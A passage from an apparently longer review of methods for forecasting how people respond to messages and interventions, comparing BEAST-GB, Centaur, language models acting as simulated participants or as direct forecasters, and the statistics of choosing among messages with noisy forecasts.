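Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. They start from BEAST, a theory in which people judge a gamble by its average payoff and by a few outcomes they imagine. People imagine some of these outcomes in a biased way, for instance as if all the gamble's outcomes were equally likely. Their hybrid, BEAST-GB, feeds BEAST's predictions and its psychological ingredients into gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

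BEAST-GB won a 2018 competition to predict people's choices. On two larger datasets, it was more accurate than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on plenty of data. It also predicted choices in new experimental settings better than a direct extrapolation from people's choices in other settings. These results are good evidence for putting theory into machine learning, but the new settings still involved gambles with stated payoffs, and a planner can't describe a text message in that form.

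Centaur, in contrast, can take any experiment that someone can describe in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by fine-tuning (further training) a language model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). For new participants in the same experiments, Centaur's average log score was −0.44, against −0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, and the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur kept an advantage when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in some kinds of task missing from its training data.

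These scores come from predicting one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. To simulate a participant, Centaur has to continue from its own earlier choices, so mistakes can build up. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that the behaviour Centaur generates this way differs systematically from people's, even though it predicts single choices well.

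In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones. In some cases Centaur still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, evidently because it had learned to rely on other patterns in the text. This would be a serious weakness for a planner, who wants to know what happens when the instructions change.

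Size may also matter less to the accuracy of such models than it appears. According to Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, models of about one billion parameters achieve much of the accuracy of larger ones when trained on the same data. They add that models fine-tuned on experiments have shown their accuracy within families of closely related studies, not in predicting the effect of a new intervention in a new population.

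### Language models as participants

A researcher can also ask an ordinary language model to play the participants, as in the tax simulations. Each simulated person sees one version of the message, and the difference between the average answers to each version is the forecast effect. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues did this with GPT-4 for 70 American survey experiments in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

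The team later published a revised version in *Nature*. In a commentary on it, the economist Bickley notes that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones, and that combining its forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. The correlation remained high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation can't explain the whole result. For a separate set of 15 megastudies, the correlation was lower, but similar to that of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy resembles a planner's problem more closely than a collection of surveys on different subjects does.

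Batistoni and colleagues put simulated participants to a harder test, using the Swedish and Ghanaian trials of payments for COVID-19 vaccination. They split each trial into a 20% pilot, a second 20% to combine with the simulations, and a final 60% to score the forecasts. They tried GPT-4o as released, and four smaller open models with and without extra training on related studies, the pilot, or both.

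In the final Swedish sample, the payment raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points. The last column of the table is the root-mean-square error over all five treatments in that trial, several of which were nudges without money.

| Source of the forecast | Forecast effect of the payment | Error over five treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing works | 0 | 2.3 |
| Read the effect off the pilot | 2.6 | 1.7 |
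| GPT-4o, as released | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Open models, as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | 2.3 to 24.7 |
| Open models trained on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | 8.0 to 19.1 |
| Open models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 2.3 to 3.0 |
| Open models trained on both | 0.9 to 4.1 | 1.3 to 3.3 |

Predicting that nothing would work was at least as accurate as most of these models. The lower errors are weak evidence too, because chance variation in the human results could alone produce an error of up to 3.5 points. After training on the pilot, the models matched the vaccination rate in most groups, but they did so by copying the pilot's results, including those due to chance. In Ghana, the models learned which villages had high vaccination rates in the pilot, which was little help with villages they had never seen. Village names explained 96% to 99% of the variation in their predictions.

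GPT-4o forecast an effect of 4.2 points, the same as the published effect in the Swedish trial. The trial came out before GPT-4o was trained, so the model may have been reproducing the published figure. The trial is also in the training data of one of the open models, OLMo 2, but the two released versions of OLMo 2 forecast effects of 0.2 and 0.5 points. Training on a result doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce it, so memorisation is hard to detect from the scores.

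These models are much weaker than the best now available, so newer ones may forecast less erratically. Their poor results against ordinary regression are harder to dismiss. In 72 comparisons where both were trained on the same data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better once and clearly worse 26 times.

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* cites earlier studies which found that simulated people also tend to be too much alike, and this can distort the forecast for a whole population. Suppose 1,000 people would each need some payment to get vaccinated, with the amounts spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 kronor. A payment of 200 kronor would persuade 200 of them. A simulation in which everyone needs about 500 kronor would predict that it persuades nobody, and one in which everyone needs about 150 would predict that it persuades everybody. Simulated people can also differ from each other in the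 wrong ways. Three of the four open models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, which was largely untrue of the real participants.

Language models can also be too rational in games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects fifteen comparisons with human players. In one, models with better reasoning moved closer to the theoretical solution than to what people do. In others, the models were more generous or cooperative than people. Many of these studies used old models, but the first result fits the suspicion, raised by the tax simulations, that a stronger model can be worse at simulating people.

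Another weakness is in predicting interactions, which are effects that depend on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* summarises a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. For example, a reminder might work for new members but not for old ones, and a planner who wants to send different messages to different people has to predict such differences.

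Researchers can use simulated answers more safely by combining them with real ones. They measure the model's average error on people whose behaviour they have observed, then subtract it from its predictions for everyone else. A bad model then makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In the Swedish trial, the number of real participants was worth

1 / (1 − 0.75ρ²)

times as much after this correction, where ρ measures how well the predictions track individual behaviour beyond what the analysis already takes into account. With ρ = 0.4, 1,000 participants are worth about 1,136. The largest gain was 15%, and a regression on four survey questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of it. In Ghana the models gave no detectable gain. Spreading the same number of observed participants over more villages would have cut the standard error by 31% to 41%.

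### Language models as forecasters

Asking a model to forecast the result directly avoids the problem of having it play a person, because a good forecaster can account for people's inconsistency without being inconsistent. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models without web access researchers' registered plans for their experiments, and compared the forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD) to put different outcomes on one scale.

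The table gives the mean squared error on the newest results, which are 862 effects from 21 papers released from May 2026 onwards. The last column covers the effects with a known standard error and subtracts the part of the error due to chance in the trials.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | After removing chance in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
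| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |

GPT-6 Astra's error in the last column is less than half that of either simple rule. The last three models differ only slightly. The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Each produced a range that should contain 80% of results, and for every model except GPT-5.1 the range contained 75% to 83% of them. Wider ranges went with larger errors.

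This is far better evidence than a correlation on old surveys, because the experiments were new and nearly all were randomised trials. Leaked results seem an unlikely explanation, because when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, the models still beat the average of the rest. But the sample favours well-documented research. Of 14,103 questions drawn from the plans, only 1,459 remained after matching and screening, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. The models were also compared with simple rules, not with experts forecasting the same trials.

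GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD and its average error was 0.098 SD. For a vaccination rate like the Swedish one, these errors equal about 2.4 and 4.4 percentage points, while the payment raised vaccination by 4.2 points. Forecasts this accurate could keep a planner from backing an idea on an inflated claim that it would add 20 points, but they would often be too rough to choose between ideas that would add 3 and 5.

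### When the highest forecast is the wrong choice

Most of these scores pool experiments on different topics, but a planner usually has one goal and many ways to pursue it. Suppose a forecaster predicts the effects, in percentage points, of three messages in each of three campaigns.

| Campaign | True effects of messages A, B and C | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Vaccination | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |
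| Paying tax on time | 21, 22, 23 | 23, 22, 21 |

Across all nine messages, the correlation between forecast and actual responses is 0.98, because the forecasts are higher for campaigns that get strong responses. But a planner who picks the message with the highest forecast in each campaign chooses the worst one every time.

Random errors do similar damage when there are many options. Imagine 20 messages for one campaign, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and forecasts with independent errors of 2 points. If average effects differ between campaigns by 5 points, the correlation across campaigns is still 0.93. Within the campaign it is only 0.45. A message can have the highest forecast because it is good or because the forecaster was too generous to it, and when the messages are nearly equal, generosity is usually the larger part. The share of the top forecast's lead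 that is real is, on average,

s² / (s² + e²) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%,

where s is the spread of the true effects and e the spread of the errors. The top forecast will exceed the average by about 4.2 points, and the message will deliver 0.8. The best of the 20 would have delivered 1.9.

Trials have a milder form of the same problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The smallest significant gain at the gym was 0.14 visits, which suggests a standard error of about 0.07. If all 53 programmes had truly added 0.2 visits, and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would still have been about 0.36. The actual winner's estimate was 0.40. Duckworth and Milkman recommend moving the winner's estimate towards the average before relying on it. This correction, called shrinkage, makes the estimate more accurate, but it doesn't change the ranking when all the options are equally uncertain.

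The planner can do better by using forecasts to decide which messages to test. In the example, testing the five messages with the highest forecasts, in a trial large enough to identify the best of them, would gain about 1.6 of the possible 1.9 points. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, also recommend using simulations to choose what to test. In three foreign-policy experiments, their simulated participants correctly predicted the direction of the effects but could misjudge the size.

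When choosing which ideas to test, a planner may do better to rank them by an optimistic forecast than by the average one. An uncertain idea has more chance of being excellent, and the planner can drop it if the trial goes badly. Vivalt tried ranking ideas by the value that the result had only a 10% chance of exceeding, which replaced between 21% and 40% of the ideas in the top tenth. Some of the replacements may have ranked higher only because researchers planned to test them on few people, since the forecast range includes chance variation in the trial as well as uncertainty about the idea.

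Testing fewer messages saves a lot of money because the trial needs fewer people. If 30% of people respond without a message, a trial needs about 44,000 people per message to detect a difference of 1 percentage point between two messages with 90% power. That is 880,000 people for all 20 messages, or 220,000 for the five with the best forecasts.
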